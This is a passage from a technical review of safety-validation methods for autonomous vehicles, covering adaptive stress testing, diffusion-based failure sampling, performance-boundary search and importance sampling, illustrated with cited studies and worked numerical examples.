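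*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. At each of up to 50 steps, the solver sets six numbers that determine how the pedestrian moves and how far off the car's sensors are. In place of log p, the paper uses the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from the mean. This is only a rough substitute, because one error of four standard deviations has the same total distance as four errors of one standard deviation, but under a normal distribution the four small errors are about 400 times as probable.

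The solver can be a tree search or a neural network. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. In each round it follows a branch to its end, adds a new disturbance, completes the run with further disturbances from a simple rule, and uses the total reward to update every node on the way. To decide which branch to follow, it picks the disturbance a in situation s with the highest value of

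Q(s, a) + c √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)),

where Q is the average reward so far, N(s) counts the visits to the situation, N(s, a) counts how often the solver has tried that disturbance there, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1, and one disturbance has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries while another has averaged 0.4 over 5. Their values are 0.88 and 1.30, so the search tries the second one next. It looks worse so far, but five tries are little evidence.

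Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to pick the disturbances, adjusting it after each batch of runs so that high rewards become more common. Koren and Kochenderfer used a network with a memory, which needs only its own previous disturbance and the starting conditions as inputs. The tester therefore doesn't have to read the simulator's internal state, and one network can cover starts with the car 26 to 44 m from the crosswalk and moving at 8 to 14 m/s. According to Corso and colleagues, reinforcement learning works well for long runs, but it can need many simulations and its training can be brittle.

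Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe an early use of the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They searched for failures in prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. The researchers, who were on the validation team, looked for the most likely near-collisions between two or three simulated aircraft and reported them to the developers while the design could still change. ACAS X later became the next international standard.

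The simulator modelled sensors, aircraft and pilots in too much detail for the solver to control each of them directly, so Lee and colleagues had the solver choose seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. The simulator uses each seed to draw its next disturbances from its probability model, and the same list of seeds always replays the same encounter. The solver's tree search could therefore return to a promising encounter and continue it differently without reading the simulator's state. Koren and colleagues show one of the resulting encounters, in which two aircraft have to cross paths and the pilots' responses to the system's instructions bring the aircraft too close together.

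### Learning to generate failures

A developer may want a representative collection of failures as well as the most likely one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims to draw failures in proportion to their probability. For the braking car, this means drawing from the part of the normal distribution below 21 m. More than nine in ten draws would lie between 18 and 21 m, and practically none would be near 0.

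One method uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. In training, an algorithm adds random noise to examples step by step until nothing recognisable is left, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then produce new examples from pure noise. Here the examples are sequences of disturbances, each labelled with the robustness value of the run it caused, so the tester can use the trained model to generate a sequence for a particular robustness value.

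At first there are few or no failures to train on, so the method approaches them gradually:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run them and record their robustness values.
2. Set a threshold that separates the least safe share of the runs, such as the lowest 30%, from the rest.
3. Train the diffusion model to produce sequences for a requested robustness value.
4. Request new sequences with values between the threshold and failure, and run them.
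5. Add the new runs to the collection, lower the threshold to the least safe share of these runs, and retrain on the unsafe part of the collection.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the threshold reaches the failure level.

In the braking example, the lowest 30% of the first draws are ranges below about 37.4 m. None of them is likely to be a collision, but a model trained on them produces short ranges more often, and each round brings the ranges closer to 21 m. The result approximates the true distribution of failures, because a network learns it from a limited number of runs.

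Delecki and colleagues tried the method on five simulated problems. In one, an autopilot has to pull an F-16 out of a dive that starts at 600 feet. The disturbances are errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, 1,200 numbers in all. In another, a lunar lander must touch down on its pad. The researchers estimated the probability of a miss at 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ from two billion random runs, which took 520 days of computing. The diffusion method was limited to 100,000 runs, in which random sampling would most likely find no failure. Delecki and colleagues report that their samples matched the true failures more closely, and covered more kinds of failure, than samples from adaptive stress testing or another common method.

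### A commercial truck planner

Researchers have mostly tried these methods on simple driving software that fails fairly often. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers from Torc Robotics to apply both methods to the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner uses a hierarchy of rules to pick a path, then optimises it for safety and comfort. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

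The noise follows a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that grows with distance. The standard deviation is 0.02x + 1 m along the road and 0.00625y + 0.2 m across it, where x and y are the distances to the other vehicle in those directions. For a vehicle 50 m ahead and 3.5 m to the side, the standard deviations are 2 m and 0.22 m. These values represent the largest errors a specification would allow a perception system to make, not errors measured on a real system.

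Random sampling from this noise found no collision in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. With a simple textbook driver model in place of the commercial planner, 40.1% of random runs ended in a collision, so success on that model says little about how a search will do on a product. Warner and colleagues then trained each search method on 1,000 runs and evaluated it on 300 more:

| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
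|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Including training, each method used 1,300 runs, still fewer than random sampling. During training, diffusion sampling caused collisions in 2.4% of runs and adaptive stress testing in 87.7%. None of these percentages is the truck's collision rate, because both methods are designed to choose noise that leads to collisions. To estimate a failure probability from such samples, a tester has to reweight them, as importance sampling does.

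If the logarithms are natural, a difference of 1,380 in log-probability means that the noise sequences from diffusion sampling are typically about 10⁵⁹⁹ times as probable as those from adaptive stress testing. The exact factor means little, because each total covers only the time up to the collision and the runs can differ in length, but the diffusion sequences are clearly more probable. Warner and colleagues rate the diffusion failures about as likely as ordinary random runs. Adaptive stress testing mostly found collisions that need a long series of unlikely errors.

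Part of that gap may come from the settings. One setting is α, the penalty for ending a run without a collision. In a preliminary comparison with 300 training runs per setting, adaptive stress testing with α = 10,000 caused collisions in 96% of runs, with an average log-probability of −5,360. With α = 1,000, it caused collisions in only 72% of runs, but they were more probable, with an average of −2,124. A large penalty pushes the solver to crash the truck, however improbable the crash. The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network, mattered even more. The collision rate was 96% at a learning rate of 0.0003 and 3% at 0.001. A tester who had tried only 0.001 might have concluded that the truck was hard to crash.

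### When every failure is the same failure

An optimiser that has found a high-scoring failure gains little by searching for a different one. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive stress testing can settle on a local optimum. The collisions it found for the truck were variations on a few patterns, which a principal component analysis sorted into three groups. When Warner and colleagues made the cut-in distance 5 m longer or shorter, the noise learned for the original distance still caused a collision in every run. That makes the failure easy to reproduce, but repairing it might leave other failures undiscovered.

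This hardly matters to a developer who wants any failure to work on, since they can repair it and search the new version again. It matters much more to someone who wants a list of the ways a system fails. The tester can then reward the solver for finding failures unlike earlier ones, or sample from the whole distribution of failures. Sampling methods can still underrepresent some kinds of failure. The cross-entropy method fits a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, to the least safe runs, draws new runs from it and repeats. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* found that in one driving scenario this method drew far too many failures from a rare group in the middle and too few from the groups on either side.

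A likely reason is that a single bell curve fitted to two separate groups is highest between them. The diffusion model in that 2025 paper captured the spread of failures better, and up to 21.34% of its samples led to a collision. In this one scenario, though, the cross-entropy method produced more failures per run.

A tester can also search directly for tests that make a system behave in different ways. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a dissertation by Langford (2022), presents Enki, an evolutionary tool that does this for image-processing networks. A test is a set of conditions, such as the position, size and blur of a raindrop on the lens. Enki adds the raindrop to a sample of images, runs the network on them and records its behaviour, including its accuracy and which neurons are active. It then favours the tests whose results differ most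 from those already in an archive.

The novelty score is the average distance from a new result to the nearest results in the archive, of which Langford uses three. Suppose results are compared by accuracy alone, and the archive holds tests with accuracies of 90%, 88%, 87% and 60%. A new raindrop that gives an accuracy of 89% scores 1.3, because the three nearest results are 1, 1 and 2 points away. One that gives 40% scores 38.3 and is far more likely to enter the archive. Two raindrops that look almost alike can both stay in the archive if they affect the network differently. In one experiment, large raindrops near the centre of the image produced the widest range of results.

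Enki also found harder tests than random sampling did. A network that classifies small photographs scored 53 percentage points lower under Enki's brightness settings than under random ones, and 18 points lower under Enki's raindrop settings. For a network that detects objects in street images, the share of objects found was 6 points lower with Enki's brightness settings and 7 points lower with its raindrops. Enki outperformed a tool designed to activate as many neurons as possible, too. Darker images activated fewer neurons and caused more mistakes, so rewarding neuron coverage steered that tool towards easier images.

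Some of the difficulty is artificial, because the brightness scale runs down to 0, a completely black image in which no network can recognise anything. Enki also ignores how likely a condition is, and because it looks for a wide range of behaviour, many of its tests do not cause failures. It is therefore better suited to exploring how a component responds than to ranking the component's failures by importance.

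Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared two searches on the same traffic. An attacking car drives ahead of several others and has to make them crash while staying safe itself. The other cars use adaptive cruise control, with rule-based lane changes. The cross-entropy method adjusts a manoeuvre that follows a template, whereas reinforcement learning controls the attacker's steering and acceleration freely. The averages over four repetitions were:

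| Scenario | Search | Failures in 1,000 runs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 s |
| One lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 s |
| Several lanes | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 s |
| Several lanes | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 s |

In a single lane, the attacker can do little except brake and accelerate, and a template for those actions works well. With several lanes, reinforcement learning found more failures per run, but its runs took over three times as long, so it found 1.3 failures per minute of simulation compared with 3.2 for the template. The failures found by reinforcement learning were more varied in the single lane, but the two measures of variety disagreed for several lanes. Chang, Vargas and colleagues also call these failures more realistic because the attacker drove more like an ordinary car, but the differences are much smaller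 than the variation between repetitions. The best choice depends on the scenario and on how long each simulation takes.

### Implausible failures and unavoidable ones

Including log p in the reward steers the search away from implausible failures, but only partly, as the truck study shows. The disturbance model can also give the search wrong probabilities. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent, and the truck study likewise adds up log-probabilities step by step. Real perception errors often persist, for instance when a detector misjudges a vehicle's length for as long as it is in view. Ten successive errors of two standard deviations are about 500 million times less probable than ten errors of zero if the errors are independent, but only about 7 times less probable if one lasting error causes all ten. A search that assumes independence will therefore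 avoid some failures that are quite likely on the road.

This also weakens one of Warner and colleagues' arguments for their noise model. They reason that a real sensor that meets the specification makes errors no larger than the simulated ones, so the truck should be at least as safe with it. That is plausible if only the size of the errors matters, but a sensor with smaller, longer-lasting errors could be more dangerous.

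Other failures are plausible but not the system's fault. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Since a search can nearly always find a case like this, a collision alone is poor evidence of a defect. Weighting by probability makes such cases rarer, and a tester can also penalise disturbances in which other road users break traffic laws. The drawback of this penalty is that real drivers break traffic laws, and a good system should cope with many of their mistakes.

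After the search, Warner and colleagues checked whether braking could have prevented the collisions that their diffusion method found. They calculated the deceleration the truck would have needed in each case and compared it with 7 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. Of the nine collisions in 300 runs, four required harder braking than that, and they classed these as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, with a time to collision below 1.5 s but no impact. Adaptive stress testing found far more collisions, but they don't report the same breakdown for it, so it is unclear how many of those braking could have prevented.

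A collision can be classed as unavoidable even though the planner caused it by waiting too long to brake. Suppose a truck closes at 10 m/s on a vehicle 20 m ahead. It needs to brake at 2.5 m/s², which is easy. If the planner does nothing for 1.3 s, the gap shrinks to 7 m and the truck needs 7.1 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver, so the same test would now class the collision as unavoidable. In the study, the required deceleration passed the limit on average 0.23 s before impact, but the time to collision had fallen below its warning level 2.24 s before impact. Some of the four collisions may therefore be the planner's fault.

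Another way to separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones is to compare two systems. Lee and colleagues' differential version of adaptive stress testing runs two simulators side by side with the same disturbances and looks for likely cases in which the new system fails and the old one does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with the older TCAS. If the older system avoids the collision, the collision was clearly avoidable. The comparison suits a developer who wants to know whether an update has made anything worse, but it misses any failure that both systems share, including those that a better design would have prevented.

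## Where does success turn into failure?

A search can find a thousand collisions without showing where failure begins. If the invented car hits the pedestrian at 20 m/s with a detection range of 30 m, the tester knows that 30 m is too short, but not whether 35 m or 45 m would be enough. To find out, the tester has to locate the performance boundary, a region of the test space where a small change in conditions causes a large change in performance. An operator who knows the boundary can keep the vehicle in conditions on the safe side. Knowing the boundary also helps a test crew choose a few expensive field tests, because the crew would learn little from a run so far from the boundary that it is almost certain to succeed or fail.

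With a single condition, bisection finds the edge quickly. Suppose the tester doesn't know the braking formula and can only run the car at 20 m/s and see whether it stops. It fails at 30 m and succeeds at 50 m. Each new run goes in the middle of the interval that still contains the edge:

| Run | Detection range | Outcome | The edge lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 m | stops | 30 and 40 m |
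| 2 | 35 m | collision | 35 and 40 m |
| 3 | 37.5 m | collision | 37.5 and 40 m |
| 4 | 38.75 m | stops | 37.5 and 38.75 m |
| 5 | 38.125 m | collision | 38.125 and 38.75 m |

The formula gives an edge of 38.57 m, which is inside the last interval. Counting the runs at both ends, bisection needs seven runs to narrow the range from 30 to 50 m down to that interval, while an even grid with spacing equal to the interval's width needs 33.

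At this edge, the verdict switches from pass to fail, although the impact speed rises gradually from zero. At 38.125 m, the car is 0.45 m short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the pedestrian at 2.5 m/s. At 30 m, it hits them at 11 m/s. The edge is sharp only because the requirement counts any contact as a failure. At other edges, the behaviour itself changes abruptly, for instance when a vehicle gives up its mission and turns back.

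Bisection becomes impractical when there are many conditions. If speed varies too, the edge is a curve, and one bisection finds only one point on it. With ten conditions, a tester could try every combination of five levels for nine of them and bisect along the tenth. At five runs per bisection, that takes 5⁹ × 5 runs, or nearly ten million, as many as the full grid.

Bisection also assumes that the outcome changes only once along the line. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, give a counterexample from CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a vending machine and two waste bins beside the road and moved them further into the lane in steps. TFv6, a learned driving system, refused to pass in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into the lane. It passed cleanly in every run only at the step where the objects stuck out furthest. Bisection can't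 be used on conditions that have no order, such as the type of object, because there is no midpoint between a chair and a mailbox. In another test, with objects that all stuck out by 0.5 m, TFv6 refused to pass a vending machine and a plastic chair in two of three runs each, but passed twelve other objects every time.

### The Range Adversarial Planning Tool

The Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, looks for boundaries in several dimensions at once. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues (2017), in *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet*, developed it for military test ranges, which can run very few live tests of each vehicle. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that has to reach a waypoint and then a recovery point before its battery runs out. The vehicle's decision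 software is a deliberately simple path planner with no learned parts, so the example shows how the search works on a black box but not how learned software behaves near its limits.

Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley (2019), in *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles*, describe a later version, which works as follows:

1. The tester defines the state space, meaning the parameters to vary and their ranges. In the 2017 example, these are the east and north coordinates of three obstacles, six numbers in all.
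2. The tester writes a score tree. Its leaves are measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. Thresholds turn them into successes and failures, and the tree combines these into two verdicts, one on whether the vehicle completed its mission and one on whether it stayed safe.
3. The tool runs scenarios and uses the results to pick new ones. Its best rule, nearest-neighbour density and variance, favours points that are far from earlier tests and whose nearest tested neighbours have different results.
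4. A clustering algorithm groups the scenarios by performance.
5. The tool pairs scenarios from different groups that are close neighbours in the state space.

The sampling rule needs both variance and distance. The variance of the pass-or-fail results from a candidate's four nearest tests is highest, at 0.25, when two succeeded and two failed, and it is 0 when all four succeeded. Using variance alone would keep placing tests near the first stretch of boundary found, while using distance alone would spread them evenly, like a Sobol sequence.

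The pairs from the last step are the tool's main product. The two scenarios in one pair differ only in an obstacle's x-coordinate, which is 0.80 in one and 0.79 in the other. The vehicle collides in one scenario, while in the other it avoids the collision, estimates that the way round is too long for its remaining fuel, and heads for the recovery point. An engineer comparing the two runs has only one difference in setup to consider. According to *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, Mullins's dissertation, naval test facilities have used RAPT, and testers validated field tests designed with it on a real vehicle at Keyport.

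The early version assumed that the same scenario always gives the same result. Mullins and colleagues then let results vary by simulating navigation drift and disturbances in the ocean current. They generated 40,000 scenarios with five parameters (the start time and the latitude and longitude of an obstacle and a no-go area) and ran each scenario ten times. The vehicle can detect obstacles with sonar, but it can avoid a no-go area only by knowing its own position. In one scenario, three runs ended differently: full success, a safe run with an incomplete mission, and a complete mission with a safety violation. The planning software didn't allow for navigation error, so even a small drift caused failures.

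The researchers then built artificial systems with one and two dimensions, similar noise and a known edge, and compared RAPT's sampling with a Sobol design. They measured what share of the tests fell within 0.01 units of the edge and how much of the edge the tests covered. RAPT did better on both measures at low noise, but its advantage shrank as the uncertain band around the edge widened. At a standard deviation of 0.35, RAPT spread its tests as evenly as the Sobol design, because outcomes overlapped throughout the space and there was no longer an edge to focus on. This is a sensible way to fail, since the tester ends up no worse off than with an even spread.

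Noise also affects the pairs. When the simulated drift reached 1 m/s, RAPT classified the whole test space as boundary. To fix this, Mullins and colleagues clustered the scenarios by continuous measurements, such as the distance to the recovery point, instead of by success and failure. The boundaries then stayed in place at every drift rate. In a typical pair based on success and failure, the vehicle behaves the same way in both scenarios but touches the no-go area in one of them. In a pair based on continuous measurements, the vehicle decides to turn back at a different time in each scenario. Pairs of this second kind are more useful for debugging the decision software, but they don't indicate whether the mission will succeed, because at high drift the vehicle consistently missed its target while these boundaries stayed the same.

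### Predicting the edge with a surrogate model

A continuous score can also reduce the number of tests needed. In the braking example, the first two runs have margins of −8.57 m at 30 m and +11.43 m at 50 m. A straight line through these points crosses zero at 38.57 m, so the tester can locate the edge without any of the five bisection runs. The line is a surrogate model, a quick-to-run statistical model fitted to test results that predicts the outcomes of tests nobody has run.

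The margin of a real vehicle is rarely a straight line, so testers often use a Gaussian process. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, and for every untested point it predicts a score μ and a standard deviation σ, which is larger where there are few tests nearby. A search can use both numbers to choose the next test. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe several such rules, including one called straddle. It picks the point with the highest value of

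1.96σ − |μ − θ|,

where θ is the score at the edge, here a margin of 0. Take three candidate tests:

| Candidate | Predicted margin μ | Standard deviation σ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside the safe region | +15 m | 2 m | −11.1 |
| Near the edge, many tests nearby | +1 m | 0.5 m | 0.0 |
| Near the edge, few tests nearby | −3 m | 4 m | +4.8 |

The rule picks the third, where the true margin could easily be on either side of zero. An early version of RAPT also used a Gaussian process, with a rule that combined uncertainty with the predicted slope. Mullins and colleagues report that, on artificial functions with sharp, known edges, it covered nearly the whole boundary with fewer than half as many tests as Latin hypercube sampling.

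Standard Gaussian processes assume that the score changes smoothly, so where it jumps, they fit a slope and put the boundary between success and failure in the wrong place. Betti and colleagues add that the score may never equal θ. For example, if θ is 0 and the score jumps from −3 to +5 at the boundary, no test will return a score of 0.

Classification avoids this problem by predicting whether a test passes or fails instead of predicting its score. A Gaussian-process classifier models a hidden score and converts it into a probability of failure. The boundary is where this probability is 50%, and a simple rule picks the test whose predicted probability is closest to that value. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018), which deals with models of the heart's electrical activity, instead bases its choice on the probabilities of the two most likely classes. *An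 Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (2022), motivated by autonomous driving, uses the probability that the model misclassifies a bad result.

In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) used such a classifier on a simulated radar-equipped car approaching the end of a traffic jam in a bend. They varied the car's speed, the speed of the last vehicle in the jam and the width of the radar's field of view. The car collided when it was travelling at 47.27 km/h, the last vehicle was moving at 15.76 km/h and the field of view was 11.36°. It avoided a collision when those values were 46.97 km/h, 15.30 km/h and 13.33°. The classifier placed a point on the boundary between these two cases, at 47.25 km/h, 15.5 km/h and 12.25°.

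Batsch and colleagues chose all their tests in advance, by random or Latin hypercube sampling, and left adaptive selection to later work. With 100 tests each, the two sampling methods gave boundaries up to 4.5 units apart, on a scale that mixes km/h and degrees. With 1,000 tests each, the largest gap fell to 1.25. However, the computation needed for the surrogate model grows with the cube of the number of tests, so ten times as many tests require about a thousand times as much computation. Bayesian Safety Validation, a method for estimating failure probabilities, uses the same kind of surrogate.

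### Boundary pairs for a driving network

*Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) presents GenBo, which applies bisection to a learned system without using a surrogate model. The system tested was Dave-2, a neural network that steers a car from camera images. The tests varied only the car's starting state (its position, direction and speed) and kept the track and weather the same. In a boundary state pair, the car stays in its lane for 12.5 seconds from one starting state and leaves the lane from the other. The two states may differ by at most 0.4 m in position, 7.2° in direction and 3 km/h in speed.

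The search starts from two neighbouring states in which the network succeeds. It makes both states harder in up to three steps by moving the car away from the centre of the lane, turning it away from the direction of the road or raising its speed. If the network fails from both states at the end, a binary search looks for the step where it fails from only one. In one pair, the car starts in the same place and direction, but stays on the road at about 24 km/h and leaves it at about 27 km/h.

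Biagiola and Tonella searched for pairs in four versions of the network, saved at different stages of training, and in an autopilot with full knowledge of the track. Each search had a budget of about 400 simulations, not counting repeats, and they ran nine searches per driver. They compared GenBo with a simple evolutionary algorithm that makes the same kinds of changes:

| Driver | Pairs found by GenBo | Pairs found by the evolutionary algorithm | Recovery from other drivers' GenBo states |
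|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (least trained) | 10.7 | 5.2 | 16% |
| Network 2 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 55% |
| Network 3 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 72% |
| Network 4 (most trained) | 5.9 | 0.8 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0 | 99% |

All four networks can drive two full laps of this track from a normal start, so an ordinary test would rate them equal. In the last column, the first two differ clearly from each other and from the rest. The difference between networks 3 and 4 is too small to matter.

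The pairs were also useful as training data. Biagiola and Tonella had the autopilot drive from the states where a network had failed, added the images and steering angles to the original training set, and retrained the network. On eight other tracks, the average success rate rose from 8.8% to 32.8% for network 3 and from 18.8% to 32.5% for network 4, though each retrained network still failed every run on three of the tracks. Retraining with the evolutionary algorithm's pairs raised the rates less, to 22.8% and 19.5%, but that algorithm had also found fewer pairs. The original training data came from an autopilot driving along the middle of the lane, so some of the benefit may come from any examples of returning to the middle, whether or not they lie at a boundary. More recently, *ScenePilot* (2026) has used boundaries to help generate difficult encounters with other road users.

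### When the edge is a band

If outcomes vary, a single run near the edge is weak evidence of where the edge lies. Suppose the invented car's detection range has a standard deviation of 4.5 m and the tester can set only its mean. At 20 m/s and a mean of 40 m, the car hits the pedestrian in 38% of runs. If the first bisection run is one of these, the search continues between 40 and 50 m and misses 38.57 m, where the collision probability is 50%.

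Biagiola and Tonella therefore ran each candidate pair three more times and kept it if it was a boundary pair in at least two of them. After the search, they repeated each pair ten times and kept it if it was still a boundary pair in at least one. This standard is lenient because two states that each fail half the time will give different results in half of all repetitions, so a pair can pass even if neither state is more dangerous than the other.

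Bulat and colleagues instead treat the edge as a point on a probability curve. When they ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same settings, they got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. They therefore run each setting several times and fit the curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − x*))),

where x is the condition they vary, β is the steepness and x* is the edge, the value at which the probability is 50%. Resampling the runs gives an interval for x*.

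One study fits separate curves for how often a system attempts a manoeuvre and how often it completes it without contact. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that ranges from 3.64 m wide to completely closed. TFv6, a learned system, attempts the gap half the time at a width of 2.82 m (95% interval 2.59 to 3.06 m) and passes without contact half the time at 2.84 m. BridgeDrive, another learned system, passes without contact half the time at 2.90 m, but it attempts every gap, including the closed one, and pushed a parked car as far as 55 m. A tester who measured only passes without contact would have rated the two systems about equal.

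The 50% point is convenient for comparing systems but is far from a safe limit. The invented car's collision probability falls to 1% only when its mean detection range reaches 49.0 m, over 10 m beyond the 50% point. Locating the 1% point takes many more runs than Bulat and colleagues' three per setting, because a system that fails 10% of the time will still succeed in all three runs in 73% of cases.

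### Several dimensions and separate regions

Recent boundary searches for vehicles mostly vary only a few conditions at a time. Bulat and colleagues vary one. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) demonstrates its search for hazardous regions on a scenario where another car cuts in, which has three parameters. Neither search varies more parameters than Batsch and colleagues, who use three, and both vary fewer than RAPT's obstacle example, which has six.

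The edge between success and failure measured in one dimension may shift when another condition changes. In Bulat and colleagues' tests, SimLingo, a driving system based on a vision-language model, needed 3.38 m to pass between two parked cars, more than any other system whose edge they could locate. Between a vending machine and street barriers, it needed 2.44 m, less than any other system. A specification with one minimum width for SimLingo would be wrong for at least one of these obstacles.

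Two general-purpose methods from 2026 are designed for problems with many dimensions. *High-dimensional Level Set Estimation with Trust Regions and Double Acquisition Functions*, by Ngo, Phan Trong and colleagues, combines a global search for parts of the boundary with a local search that refines them. Betti and colleagues generate candidate tests by moving along a classifier's estimated boundary, then select a well-spread batch. They report that their method's advantage over others grows with the number of dimensions and the curvature of the boundary. The method assumes that repeated runs give the same result, which CARLA does not guarantee.

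Moving along the edge keeps a search from repeatedly testing the same stretch of boundary, which is one of the two problems Betti and colleagues describe. It doesn't solve the other, that failures may form several separate regions. Suppose the braking car fails in thick fog and also in clear air when the sun is low. A search that starts at the edge of the fog region can trace that whole edge without ever testing a low sun. RAPT prioritizes points far from earlier tests, and GenBo restarts each search 40 times. Both make a search less likely to miss a region, but neither rules it out.

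With ten conditions, a failure region that spans half the range of each fills only 1/1,024 of the test space, so 200 random tests have an 82% chance of missing it. A surrogate model built on tests that missed it would show no boundary there and would do little to direct the search there.

For some simple problems, a proof can rule out hidden failure regions. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proves that in car-following, under specific settings, the set of safe scenarios is convex, so every scenario on the straight line between two safe scenarios is also safe. The invented car has the same property as long as speed and detection range are the only conditions. It stops in time at 10 m/s with a range of 13 m and at 20 m/s with a range of 40 m, so it must also do so at the midpoint, 15 m/s with a range of 26.5 m. The property may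 no longer hold when the range depends on a learned detector, which may miss a pedestrian in an unusual coat at a distance where it detects everyone else.

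## How often will the system fail, and what follows if no failure is found?

How often a system will fail in use depends on both which conditions make it fail and how often those conditions occur. A car that can't stop in thick fog will rarely crash for that reason in a town that gets an hour of fog a year. A tester can estimate the failure probability with plain Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing conditions at random from the disturbance model, running the system in each and counting the failures. This works for any black box, but it takes a great many runs when failures are rare.

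### The price of counting failures

Write P for the failure probability, and suppose that k of n independent runs fail. The estimate is k/n, and its standard error, the typical distance from the true value, is √(P(1 − P)/n). An error of 0.001 is small if P is 0.1 and enormous if P is 0.0001, so testers usually divide by P to get the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − P)/(nP)) ≈ 1/√(nP).

A test of n runs with failure probability P produces nP failures on average, and the precision of the estimate depends on how many failures the tester sees. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 100/P runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, under which estimating a failure probability of one in a million to that precision requires about 100 million runs.

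In the earlier example of the braking car at 14 m/s in light mist, the car needs 21 m to stop, and its detection range is normally distributed with mean 40 m and standard deviation 5 m. The probability P that it detects the obstacle too late is 7.2 × 10⁻⁵, so estimating P with a 10% error takes about 1.4 million runs. Warner and colleagues' truck simulations completed 2,000 runs in 26 hours. At that pace, 1.4 million runs would take about two years.

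### Sampling where the failures are

Nearly all of those runs have ranges well above 21 m, where the car stops. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, called the proposal, which makes failures common, and then corrects for the change. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) inside the expectation leaves its value unchanged:

P = E_p[1{failure}] = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1{failure}].

The tester therefore draws from q, counts each failure as its weight p(x)/q(x) instead of as 1, and averages over all n runs.

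For the car, the tester can move the centre of the bell curve from 40 m to 21 m and keep the standard deviation at 5 m. Half of the runs now end in a collision. A collision at just under 21 m has a weight of 0.00073, and one at 18 m has a weight of 0.000075, because such a short range is even rarer in reality. The relative error is

√((m/P² − 1)/n),

where m is the average squared weight, with successful runs counted as zero. Here m is 2.76 × 10⁻⁸ and P² is 5.23 × 10⁻⁹, so m/P² is 5.28. An error of 10% takes 100 × 4.28 = 428 runs instead of 1.4 million.

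The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their real probability. Every weight would then equal P, so a single run would give P exactly. But a tester would have to know P already to construct that proposal.

A bad proposal can be worse than none. Suppose the invented car has a second fault, which makes it dismiss any detection beyond 59 m as a false alarm and hit the pedestrian without braking. Ranges above 59 m are exactly as rare as ranges below 21 m, so the true failure probability doubles to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. With the proposal centred on 21 m, however, a range above 59 m comes up about once in 70 trillion draws. A tester who makes 430 draws will almost certainly miss the second fault and report 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error of 10%. More draws from the same proposal would reduce the reported error without correcting the estimate.

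The method is still unbiased, meaning its estimates are right on average over endless repetitions, but that doesn't help someone with 430 runs. The one draw in 70 trillion would have a weight of over 2.5 billion and push the estimated probability to about 6 million. A tester who knew about both faults could centre half the draws on 59 m, and 430 runs would again be enough.

### Learning the proposal from the runs

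The cross-entropy method can find failures and also learn a proposal. To learn one, it fits each new bell curve to the least safe runs, using the weights to make likely runs count for more. Suppose it keeps the lowest 10% of ranges in the mist example and leaves the standard deviation at 5 m. With enough runs per round, the centre moves from 40 m to 31.2 m, then to 23.4 m and 19.8 m. In the third round, more than 10% of the runs are collisions, so the method fits the curve to all the collisions and stops.

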